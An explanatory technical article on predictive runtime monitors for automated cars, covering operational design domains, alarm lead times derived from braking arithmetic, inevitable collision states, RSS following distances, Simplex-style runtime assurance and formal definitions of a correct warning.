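# Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Automated Driving: Raising Alarms Before a Violation

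## Monitors, specifications and operating conditions

A runtime monitor is a program that reads observations from a running system and decides whether to raise an alarm. In automated driving, the monitor reads sensor measurements and internal signals from a moving car, and the alarm triggers a response such as braking. A predictive runtime monitor raises an alarm when it predicts that the car will violate a stated requirement within the next few seconds, ideally early enough for the response to prevent the violation.

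Commercial robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require manufacturers to monitor and report on how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). This kind of monitoring assesses vehicles after their release, whereas a runtime monitor works inside a single car and has seconds to act.

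Suppose a car is driving in automated mode at dusk in thickening fog, and another car is parked ahead at the edge of the lane. The manufacturer designed the automated car's driving system for visibility of at least 100 metres.

### Who is driving

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without continuous human control. Driver assistance can also steer and brake, sometimes both at once, but a person has to supervise it constantly. The usual distinction comes from SAE International's standard *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels and reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. Most of the examples below come from the accompanying chart, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

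| Level | Name | Example | Who drives while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Lane centring, or cruise control that adapts to the car ahead | The person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Both of these at the same time | The person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Traffic jam chauffeur | The system, until it asks the person to take over |
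| 4 | High Driving Automation | Local driverless taxi | The system, within limited conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | A driverless car for all roads and all weathers | The system |

The levels describe the role that the design gives the person, whatever the person does. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, offers the simpler test that people are still driving if the design expects them to pay attention. The level also applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway queue.

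At higher levels of automation, a person watches the road less, so software has to notice more. In the fog, a Level 2 driver should already be looking through the windscreen and is responsible for noticing both the fog and the parked car. A Level 3 driver may be looking elsewhere when the system asks them to take over. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, an industry guide, gives the example of a snowstorm, in which the system may alert the driver to resume driving. A Level 4 car may have nobody on board who can drive, so the system itself has to bring the car to a safe place.

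Automatic emergency braking resembles a monitor that can also apply the brakes. SAE International classifies it as Level 0 because it intervenes only momentarily and does not change the driver's role. From Level 3 upwards, SAE counts crash avoidance among the functions of the automated driving system.

### What the car must do, and under what conditions

A specification states precisely what the vehicle must or must not do, and a violation is the moment at which the vehicle's behaviour breaks it. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, simulates a driving car and a parked car under a very simple specification, which requires only that the car not crash into another object on the road. A stricter specification might require a gap of at least one metre, which a car could violate without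 touching anything.

Legal requirements are seldom so easy to check. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the draft UN regulation as providing that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If the car stops in good time behind the parked one and a van then hits it from behind, sensors can register the contact, but a program would have to judge who caused it. According to UN News, the adopted rules also require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's. Nobody could establish that from one approach to one parked car. A runtime monitor needs a narrower specification that it can check using measurements from the trip itself.

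The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to work. According to Sidley, the draft UN text requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a system that may operate only while it is on a motorway, pedestrians are prohibited and its speed is no more than 60 km/h. The car in the fog has one more condition, visibility of at least 100 metres, and the ODD exit is the moment when visibility falls below that figure. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a Level 5 system has an unlimited ODD, so only a system at that level has no ODD exit.

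On the simplest reading, which Shakeri calls permissive, an ODD allows every value of any attribute of the surroundings that it leaves out. If the manufacturer had written nothing about visibility, the car could drive into the thickest fog without leaving its ODD. Setting a weather limit is also difficult, because weather varies by degree and the car must measure, while driving, whatever quantity the manufacturer chose.

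### The monitor and the fallback

A monitor works from an observation trace, the sequence of sensor readings and internal signals available to it. In Cluitmans's simulations, the trace holds five basic quantities: the distance from each front corner of the moving car to the parked car, the rate at which each distance changes, and the steering angle. The simulator also supplied the exact positions of both cars, but Cluitmans withheld them from the monitor because they would be unrealistic inputs on the road.

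Visibility is not among the five quantities, so such a monitor might warn of contact with the parked car but could not detect that the fog had passed the design limit. What Shakeri calls ODD monitoring compares the current conditions, as the car's sensors measure them, with the written ODD, but does not forecast where the car will be in two seconds. A car on the foggy road would need both kinds of monitor.

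The fallback is what happens after an alarm. In the simulations, the car brakes. A real car might switch to a simpler controller, stop in a safe place or ask a person to take over. SAE International (2016) used the word more narrowly, for the response to a system failure or an ODD exit. In that usage, the person or the system either continues driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop in a safe location. The fallback matters as much as the alarm, because even a perfectly timed alarm won't prevent a violation if the response is too weak or too slow.

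### Exit, violation and harm

Writers on monitoring often treat an ODD exit and a violation as the same event. Cluitmans, for example, describes the monitor's task as anticipating an exit from the ODD, but the monitor is trained to predict collisions. This follows from defining the ODD as the situations in which the system is guaranteed to meet its specification. On the road, one event can occur without the other, and harm, meaning injury or damage, is a third event.

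An ODD exit, a violation and harm can each occur without the others. If visibility drops to 80 metres while the car passes the parked one with plenty of room, there is only an ODD exit. If the specification requires a one-metre gap and the car leaves half a metre, there is a violation but no harm. Harm occurs alone if the car brakes hard and stops well short of the parked car, but a passenger without a seat belt is hurt. A violation and harm can also occur together without an exit, as when the car misjudges the distance on a clear evening, with every design condition satisfied, and scrapes the parked car's door. An exit can also follow a violation, for example if the car scrapes the door and reaches thick fog a minute later.

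The UN text also distinguishes violation from harm. Alongside the rule against causing collisions, Sidley quotes a requirement that the system try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. This requirement still applies after the system has failed to meet the first.

How much an alarm can achieve depends on the event that triggers it. An alarm at the ODD exit may come minutes before any contact with the parked car, or there may be no contact at all. It shows that the car has left the conditions in which its designers expected it to be safe, which is a good reason to slow down or stop but does not mean a crash is coming. An alarm at the moment of contact comes too late to prevent the crash and can at best limit what follows. An alarm when the gap falls below one metre comes after the specification has been violated, but braking or steering may still prevent contact. Engineers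 can therefore get some warning by writing a stricter specification, but there will be more violations that would have led to nothing.

### Reacting and predicting

A reactive monitor raises an alarm once it has observed a violation. If the specification forbids contact between cars, the alarm comes as they touch, when it is too late to brake. A predictive monitor raises an alarm when it predicts a violation within a stated time, called the prediction horizon. For a car approaching a parked car in fog, the monitor would have to predict from the shrinking distance and the angle of the wheels that the car will hit the parked one unless something changes.

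Suppose a car will hit a parked car in ten seconds if nobody intervenes, and the fallback can prevent the collision only if the alarm comes at least three seconds before it. The latest useful alarm time is then second 7. An alarm at second 5 lets the car stop in time. Its lead time, the time between the alarm and the violation that would otherwise follow, is five seconds. An alarm at second 8 is a late alarm, and the car brakes but still hits the parked car, though more slowly. If the monitor raises no alarm at all, the result is a missed alarm.

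The horizon has to be long enough for the fallback. With the one-second horizon that Cluitmans used, every correct alarm in this invented case would be late. But a longer horizon makes false alarms more likely, because the car has more time to do something other than what the monitor predicts. An alarm is false if no violation would have occurred within the horizon even without intervention. In one of Cluitmans's scenarios, a car pulls out from behind a parked one, appears for a moment to be heading straight for it, and then steers clear. A monitor that used distance alone would be prone to stop the car unnecessarily.

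A monitor that raised an alarm all the time would never miss a failure, but the car could not drive. Cluitmans still argues that monitors should favour false alarms over missed ones, because a missed failure can have serious consequences while a needless stop is usually only a disruption. That is reasonable for the simulations, which contain two cars and no other traffic. On a foggy road with a van close behind, a needless emergency stop is itself dangerous. The acceptable number of false alarms therefore depends on the fallback, and is much higher for a gentle reduction in speed than for full braking.

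False alarms are also hard to count, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe whether it would have hit the parked car. Cluitmans could not determine this even in simulation. The car's driving was partly random, so a second run with the monitor off would not have repeated the first.

A monitor can forecast an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) in the same way as a violation. Published descriptions allow for a response either at the exit or before it. SAE International (2016) had the fallback begin "upon ODD exit", while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes a Level 4 car that moves to a minimal risk condition when it is about to leave its ODD. If the ODD required at least 100 metres of visibility, a car following the second policy in thickening fog would start looking for a place to stop before visibility fell to that limit.

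### Why testing before release does not replace monitoring

Many driving systems contain learned components, programs whose behaviour comes from training on large collections of examples. No collection can contain every situation on the road. Cluitmans gives the example of a lane-keeping component trained on camera images, which may behave unsafely when the weather or the colour of the road markings differs from anything in those images. Testing is similarly limited because a test team can try only the conditions it has thought of and can reproduce. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain (2023)* notes that the ODD of a system with learned components may even be hard to determine precisely in advance.

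This argument is about coverage and includes no figure for how often a tested car meets something new. It also applies to monitors, since a monitor trained on simulated approaches to parked cars can meet a situation that its training data lacked. But a monitor checks the trip under way in its current conditions, such as fog, which no test before release can do.

### Kinds of evidence

Calculation provides part of the evidence on whether predictive monitors work. Speed, braking and delay determine the latest useful alarm time, but not whether any monitor can meet it. Formal definitions specify what counts as a correct warning, and without them two reported error rates may not measure the same thing. Engineering analyses identify which operating conditions a car can measure while driving. A mathematical guarantee can limit how often a monitor errs, but only while its assumptions hold on the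 road. Researchers can simulate thousands of crashes and count the alarms, but simulated traffic is much simpler than real traffic. Where the fallback is a person, driver studies measure how long people take to resume control, and regulations set how much time they are allowed. Recorded failures and crash investigations involve real cars on real roads and can establish what went wrong, but they rarely establish whether an alarm a few seconds earlier would have prevented it.

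## Timing arguments: why an alarm at the violation comes too late

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) moves three metres in a tenth of a second and needs at least 75 metres to stop with firm braking. An alarm at the moment of contact is therefore far too late, and how much earlier it must come can largely be calculated.

### Where the time goes

The time from the start of a danger to the end of the response has four stages: detection, decision, actuation and the manoeuvre. Detection lasts until the monitor raises the alarm, so a slow monitor uses up part of the available lead time before raising it. Decision is the choice of a response, actuation is the wait until the brakes or steering take effect, and the manoeuvre is the braking or steering itself.

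*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a perception program that processes ten camera images a second. From some moment on, the program fails to detect an object ahead. The monitor detects the error after a delay, and the car then brakes as hard as it can. If the delay is too long, the car still hits the object.

The example gives no speeds, but at 30 m/s the vehicle travels three metres per image. If the monitor waits for five images to confirm a finding, the vehicle travels 15 metres in that time, or 30 metres if it waits for ten. Some waiting is hard to avoid because the monitor has no independent record of what is on the road. Cheng and colleagues instead list indirect checks, such as comparing the camera with another sensor or comparing successive results, which requires several images.

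Deciding how to respond can take even longer. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) notes that tactical decisions, in which the vehicle adapts its driving to what it can still do, may take seconds. It concludes that critical errors need a much faster response, possibly from a separate fallback layer. At 30 m/s, a vehicle would travel 60 metres during a two-second decision. If the fallback is a person, the delay also includes the time they need to look up and take control.

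### The lead time needed to stop

Suppose that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. After the alarm, a delay $t$ passes before the brakes act, and the car then slows at a constant rate $a$. During the delay it covers the distance $vt$. Braking takes $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, which adds $v^2/(2a)$. The alarm has to come at least this far from the obstacle:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

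Lead time assumes that nobody intervenes, so the car would cover this distance at its full speed $v$. Dividing by $v$ gives the lead time needed:

$$H = t + \frac{v}{2a}$$

For $v$ = 30 m/s, $t$ = 0.5 s and $a$ = 6 m/s² (a firm stop on a dry road), $H$ is 3.0 seconds, or 90 metres. This is the three-second margin in the earlier example of a car that would hit a parked one after ten seconds. The car takes 5.5 seconds to stop, but at constant speed it would reach the obstacle in three. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², $H$ rises to 5.5 seconds, or 165 metres.

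An alarm that comes later than this still reduces the speed of the impact, though by less than one might expect.

| Lead time | Distance at the alarm | Impact speed, dry road (6 m/s²) | Impact speed, slippery road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 15 m | 30.0 m/s | 30.0 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 30 m | 26.8 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | 60 m | 19.0 m/s | 25.1 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 75 m | 13.4 m/s | 23.2 m/s |
| 3.0 s | 90 m | No impact | 21.2 m/s |
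| 5.5 s | 165 m | No impact | No impact |

With a one-second warning, the car covers half the distance to the obstacle before the brakes act, and hits it at 26.8 m/s. With two seconds, which is two thirds of the time needed on a dry road, it still hits the obstacle at almost two thirds of its initial speed. This is because a car braking at a constant rate loses half its speed in the last quarter of its braking distance, and a late alarm cuts off that part first. The required lead time is shorter at lower speeds, and one second is enough at up to 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

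The same figures apply to the car in the fog, whose ODD requires at least 100 metres of visibility. Suppose it is travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road when the parked car comes into view at 100 metres. The alarm has to come at least 90 metres before the parked car, which leaves ten metres, or three camera images, for detection. A monitor that waits for five images raises its alarm at 85 metres, and the car hits the parked one at 7.7 m/s. On a slippery road, the car needs 165 metres to stop, so no monitor that has to see the parked car first can warn in time. Even with instant detection, the car would have to slow to about 23 m/s before the parked car came into view. The visibility limit is therefore safe only when combined with a speed limit that depends on the road's grip.

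### States with no way out

Braking in a straight line is only one way to avoid a parked car, so a more general account has to cover every action the car could take. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2003) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually collides with an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles and accounts for how quickly the robot can change its motion.

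*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a robotic vehicle heading towards a large wall at 100 km/h from two metres away. No steering or braking can prevent the collision, but a reactive monitor would not raise an alarm until contact, 0.07 seconds later. At very low speeds, the states from which collision is inevitable are nearly the same as the states of contact. The region grows quickly with speed because braking distance increases with the square of speed. Ignoring all delay, a car that can only brake, at 6 m/s², cannot avoid hitting an obstacle less than 0.3 metres away at 2 m/s, or less than 75 metres away at 30 m/s.

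A useful alarm must come before the car enters an inevitable collision state, early enough to allow for any delay before the response. An alarm before the collision can still be too late, because the car is already in such a state for some time before contact. A monitor for this specification therefore has to predict the violation.

### Time-to-react

Engineers often use time-to-collision, the time until impact if everyone continues as predicted. Alone, it does not show whether the vehicle can still escape. *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets* (Söntges, Koschi and Althoff) instead uses time-to-react, which is how long the vehicle can continue on its current path and still have an evasive trajectory available.

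Earlier methods approximated time-to-react by trying a short list of manoeuvres, such as braking, steering and hard acceleration. The review *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) describes the calculation. For each manoeuvre, one finds the latest moment at which starting it would still avoid the collision. If the manoeuvre cannot avoid the collision at all, the value is minus infinity. Time-to-react is the largest of these values, since one successful manoeuvre is enough.

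The latest useful alarm time depends on the fallback manoeuvre as well as on the road ahead. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a parked car 150 metres away, so the time-to-collision is five seconds. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres, so it must begin within 2.5 seconds. Moving two metres sideways at the same acceleration takes about 0.8 seconds, so steering can begin as late as about 4.2 seconds from now if the next lane is empty. With half a second between alarm and action, the alarm must come within 2.0 seconds if the fallback is braking, or within about 3.7 seconds if it is steering.

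A short list of manoeuvres can miss a better one, so it tends to give a time that is too early. Söntges and colleagues instead searched for the moment from which no escape is possible. They modelled the vehicle as a moving point with limits on its speed and acceleration, surrounded by a circle with a radius of 0.9 metres. Starting from a given moment on the current path, their program calculates every state the vehicle could reach in the next tenth of a second and removes those that involve a collision. It repeats this step up to the end of a three-second horizon. If no states remain, there is no escape from that starting moment or any later one, so the program can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the search interval.

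The program calculates a set that is slightly too large, so the result is an upper bound on the last time an escape is possible. Under the model and the predicted movement of other traffic, no escape exists after that time, and escape might already be impossible earlier. To see how tight the bound was, the researchers also used a trajectory planner to look for the latest escape they could construct.

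| Scenario | Speed | No escape after | Latest escape found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle on a two-lane rural road | 20 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Left turn at an urban intersection | 7 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s |
| Straight on at a T-intersection with three other road users | 14 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s |

In the third scenario, the planner's path from 0.4 seconds needed an acceleration of 10.9 m/s², above the model's limit of 10. The two methods agree closely, but they were compared on only three scenarios. Both also used the same simplified vehicle, which can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² forwards, backwards and sideways. Söntges and colleagues point out that this model cannot accurately represent a car in an emergency. The model is acceptable for calculating an upper bound because a real car can do less, but the true latest moment may therefore be well before the calculated one.

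The upper bound suits a driver-assistance system that should intervene only once a crash is certain, because it avoids taking control from a driver who could still prevent the crash. A predictive monitor needs a time at which an escape definitely exists. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for automated driving, uses a related quantity, the time left until the vehicle must begin an emergency response to avoid all predicted unreasonable risk. Its first implementation used automatic emergency braking as the escape. If that braking works as modelled, the car can avoid the predicted risk by starting to brake before the time runs out.

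The vehicle also keeps moving during the calculation, covering three metres in a tenth of a second at 30 m/s. Checking one starting moment took under 100 milliseconds in all three scenarios, and about a millisecond or less once no escape remained. A full search has to check several moments, and predicting other road users' movements added around 30 milliseconds per road user.

### A safe following distance

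On a motorway the obstacle is usually another moving car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at the driving-technology company Mobileye. One rule concerns the gap to the car in front. The gap is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even in the following case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules assume it can. The rear car goes on accelerating throughout its response time, then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

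$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a_{\text{accel}}\, \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2 a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time and $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder, and the front car at no more than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance covered during the response, the third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance derived above, with the response time as the delay.

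Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15 metres during the response time, plus up to 0.25 metres from the acceleration, and then up to 80.1 metres while braking. The front car travels at least 56.3 metres before it stops, so the safe gap is about 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds of driving. This is far less than the three seconds needed behind a parked car, which doesn't move forward while the rear car brakes.

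When the gap becomes unsafe, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate only within the assumed limit during its response time, and must then brake at the minimum rate or harder for as long as the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. The proof relies on the gap becoming unsafe before any collision can happen. At that moment the proper response is still enough to keep the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped.

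A later verification study, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), treats cars travelling in the same direction and cars approaching head-on as separate cases, on the assumption that a car stops fully before it changes gear. In the head-on case, both cars have to brake. If each is travelling at 30 m/s, holds that speed for half a second before responding and then brakes at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 180 metres. They would close that distance in three seconds if neither braked.

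RSS is practical to monitor because the program only has to compare the measured gap with the minimum gap calculated from its formula and raise an alarm when the measured gap is smaller. Although this alarm is reactive with respect to the gap rule, it is predictive with respect to a collision because the formula already accounts for the braking that has to follow. This is the stricter specification described in the previous section, with a margin that grows with speed instead of a fixed metre.

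### Handing over to a trusted controller

Runtime assurance designs apply the same reasoning in software. They pair a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simpler one that engineers trust, and switch to the trusted one while it can still keep the system safe. The best-known design is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. In a doctoral dissertation, Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) note in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that aircraft systems already use it. They treat the part that decides when to switch as a runtime monitor, and say that one difficulty in building such a monitor is that it has to be predictive.

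In its simplest form, the switch looks only one step ahead. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the system carries out the main controller's command if it leads to a safe state at the next time step, and otherwise uses the backup command. For a car that needs 75 metres to brake, looking a tenth of a second ahead is enough only if "safe" means that the backup can prevent a violation from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a way to check this by simulation. Before accepting a command, the program simulates the backup controller and checks that the system stays within its limits and ends in a set of states where the backup can hold it indefinitely. The car could, for example, simulate a full stop ten times a second and brake for real as soon as the simulation shows that waiting one more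 step would make it hit the parked car.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots on the Simplex idea and proved when the switch is early enough. A decision module runs at a fixed interval, $\Delta$. While the unverified controller is in charge, the module hands over to the trusted one if

$$\text{Reach}(s, *, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq \phi_{\text{safe}}$$

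The left side is the set of states the system could reach from its current state $s$ within two intervals. The asterisk stands for any controller, so the calculation covers every command the unverified controller might give. The right side is the set of safe states. The module therefore switches if some sequence of commands could take the system out of the safe set within $2\Delta$.

The look-ahead must cover two intervals because the module does not monitor the system between checks. If a check finds the system secure for $2\Delta$, the next check comes one interval later, when the system is still secure for another interval. The trusted controller runs at least once in every interval, so it can take over before the system leaves the safe set. With a look-ahead of only $\Delta$, the system could reach the edge of the safe set just as the next check began.

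The proof also requires that the trusted controller, started anywhere in the safe set, keeps the system there forever. The safe set must therefore exclude inevitable collision states and all other states from which this fallback would fail. If it contained every state in which the car is not touching anything, it would include a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 30 m/s, which no controller could stop in time. The $2\Delta$ covers the time between checks, and the safe set already accounts for braking distance.

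For a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², the safe set would contain every state with at least $v^2/12$ metres of room. At 30 m/s and with a check every 0.1 seconds, the rule hands over control about 83 metres from the parked car. With a check every half second, the distance is about 116 metres, because the rule has to allow for a full second of acceleration towards the obstacle. Desai and colleagues likewise note that a long interval between checks makes the system more cautious. They also let the main controller resume once the system reaches a smaller set of states, from which no command could take it out of the safe set within $2\Delta$.

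Engineers can use this design without analysing the main controller, as long as they know the full range of commands it can give. For this reason, *SOTER on ROS* (2020) recommends Simplex-based designs for robots with learned components that are hard to verify in advance. The original work tested the framework on a surveillance drone, in simulation and in flight, and the framework kept the drone safe when its main controller was unreliable or had deliberately inserted faults. But all obstacles were stationary and mapped beforehand, the model did not include wind, and the researchers assumed accurate estimates of the drone's position, conditions that do not hold on a road.

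### What the arithmetic takes for granted

All these calculations require a known fallback and a known road surface. Suppose that a monitor assumes braking at 6 m/s² and raises its alarm at 90 metres, but the road allows only 3 m/s². The car then hits the obstacle at 21.2 m/s, even though the alarm was exactly on time under the monitor's assumptions. A car can seldom measure friction directly before it brakes. A designer could always assume the lower value, but on dry roads the alarm would then come 2.5 seconds earlier than necessary.

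The behaviour of other people is harder to bound. In the RSS example, if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops 11 metres shorter. The rear car, if it had been accelerating as the rule allows, then hits it at about 11.6 m/s. Assuming a higher braking limit makes such collisions rarer but lengthens the safe gap. With no limit, the front car is treated as able to stop instantly, and the safe gap in the example grows from 39 to 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would make normal traffic impossible and want regulators to set reasonable values. They also note that a car boxed in on a multi-lane road can do nothing to guarantee that its neighbours will not hit it. They claim only that a car following their rules will not cause a collision.

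Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, found that a robot that assumes the worst of everyone around it has to stop and wait too often among many people or other robots, because the set of possible inevitable collision states becomes so large. They replaced the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, which lets the robot keep moving if someone accepts a certain risk. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states more broadly that most approximations of these states are either overly conservative or fail to give proper guarantees. A monitor on a busy street must also choose between being too cautious and accepting some risk.

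*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that a vehicle need not plan around everything that others might do, because it will observe what they actually do and can respond. For example, if a pedestrian at the kerb might step out, the car can often wait a moment to see whether they do. The paper makes an exception for a severe fault that blinds the car just after it has made a plan, because then only a path that avoids every movement others could make is safe. A monitor can also reasonably wait, but only until the latest time at which an alarm would still be useful.

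The need for prediction depends on the specification, because many violations, unlike a collision, can be undone. If a car on a clear, straight road exceeds a limit of 60 km/h by 1 km/h, an alarm at that moment is early enough, since slowing at 1 m/s² brings it back within the limit in 0.3 seconds. The car has still broken a rule never to exceed 60 km/h, but no harm has resulted. The same excess at the entrance to a tight bend on ice might already be too much. A reactive alarm is sufficient where the fallback can return the car to the permitted range before any harm follows, and a specification can include this explicitly by allowing a short time for correction.

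## Formal definitions: what counts as a warning ahead of a violation

A stopping-distance calculation gives the latest useful alarm time for a collision that will happen unless someone acts, but a monitor on the road must decide from a few sensor readings whether to raise an alarm at all. Researchers have proposed several definitions of a correct alarm for judging that decision. Some would require a perfect monitor to stop the car on almost every street, while others would allow it no alarm until the crash.

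### A monitor as a function

Formally, a monitor is a function that takes a window of recent observations and returns one of two values. Cluitmans writes it as

$$f_M : \Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{\,l} \to \{0, 1\}$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}$, the observation alphabet, is the set of all observations the monitor could receive at one time step, and $l$ is the number of steps in the window. The monitor outputs 0 for an alarm and 1 for no alarm. Cluitmans used windows of five steps, each a tenth of a second long, with five quantities at each step, so the monitor takes 25 numbers as input.

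A fixed window prevents the monitor from relying on events that no longer matter, but it also limits what the monitor can recognise. Seshia and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow a runway's centreline. A short patch of skid marks does little harm, but a long stretch can steer the aircraft off the runway. A monitor given only one step at a time could not distinguish the two cases, so Seshia and colleagues used a window of ten steps.

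The definition is so broad that even a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. The output also doesn't specify how to respond. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. Something else has to decide whether the car should brake earlier in future, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

### An ODD defined by behaviour

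The ODD described so far is a list of conditions that the manufacturer writes down, such as visibility of at least 100 metres. Torfah and colleagues defined another kind, which Cluitmans restates and which will be called the behavioural ODD here. It has three components: the observation alphabet $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}$, an observation map $\text{obs}$ and a prediction horizon of $d$ time steps. The observation map takes a full record of what the car and its surroundings did and returns the part that the monitor can see. An observation trace $\sigma$ belongs to the behavioural ODD if no continuation of $d$ steps violates the specification:

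$$\{\sigma \mid \forall \tau \in C \text{ with } \text{obs}(\tau) = \sigma,\ \forall \tau' \in \Sigma_{\text{sys}}^{\,d} \text{ with } \tau\tau' \in C:\ \tau\tau' \in \varphi\}$$

In this formula, $\tau$ is the full record up to now, and $\tau'$ is a continuation of $d$ further steps, each taken from $\Sigma_{\text{sys}}$, the set of everything that could happen in one step. $C$ is the set of records that the car can produce with the monitor switched off, and $\varphi$ is the set of records that satisfy the specification.

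The condition $\tau\tau' \in C$ limits the continuations to those that the car can produce. Cluitmans's printed formula omits this condition, so read literally it covers all sequences of $d$ steps, including one in which a parked car 500 metres away touches the bumper a tenth of a second later. Every trace would then have a bad continuation, so the behavioural ODD would be empty and a perfect monitor would always raise an alarm.

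With this condition, the definition gives sensible results. Suppose a car is approaching a parked car at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². It can cover at most 11 metres in one second. If the parked car is 12 metres away, no one-second continuation of the trace ends in contact, so the trace is inside the behavioural ODD. If the parked car is 10.5 metres away, the trace is outside the ODD, even if the driving system will probably avoid the parked car.

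A longer horizon makes the behavioural ODD smaller. With a horizon of three seconds, the same car can cover 39 metres, so the exit comes 39 metres before the parked car instead of 11. Eleven metres is too short for the fallback, because a car at 10 m/s needs about 13.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend basing the horizon on the time the fallback needs.

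A car can be inside one kind of ODD and outside the other. If the car heads straight for the parked car with 120 metres of visibility, every listed condition holds, but the trace may already be outside the behavioural ODD. A car on an empty road in thick fog has left the listed conditions, but it may still be inside the behavioural ODD because there may be nothing to hit within the horizon.

A manufacturer can write a list before the car is built, but the behavioural ODD depends on what the finished car does, so engineers have to calculate it from a model or learn it from examples. A software update that makes the car brake later changes the behavioural ODD even if no one edits a document. Shakeri points out that an ODD changes whenever the sensors or the design change, so lists are not permanent either.

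Definitions of the ODD also vary for learned components. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), some researchers monitor the ODD through the state of the vehicle and its environment, while others define it through the data that enters the learned component, such as characteristics of camera images. An unusual image may therefore count as an ODD exit in one study but not in another, whether or not it endangers the car.

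### Possible, probable and inevitable violations

A single bad continuation puts a trace outside the behavioural ODD, so an alarm under this definition means only that a violation is possible. A monitor could instead raise an alarm when a violation is probable, meaning that its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Or it could raise one only when a violation is inevitable, meaning that it will happen whatever the car does, including any fallback.

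A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a violation was possible would make the car unusable, because violations are possible almost all the time. On a street lined with parked cars, a car moving at 10 m/s is nearly always within 11 metres of a parked car, and a sudden steering error could cause contact within a second. On a two-lane road, any oncoming driver might swerve.

Cluitmans recognises that the definition requires an alarm even if only 0.1% of a trace's continuations end in a violation, although in practice it might be acceptable to drive on. That depends on how often the situation arises. A car that passed 100 parked cars a day, each with a 0.1% risk of contact, would hit one every ten days on average, but stopping for each would mean 100 stops a day. Neither is acceptable, so a gentler fallback than stopping would suit such a risk better.

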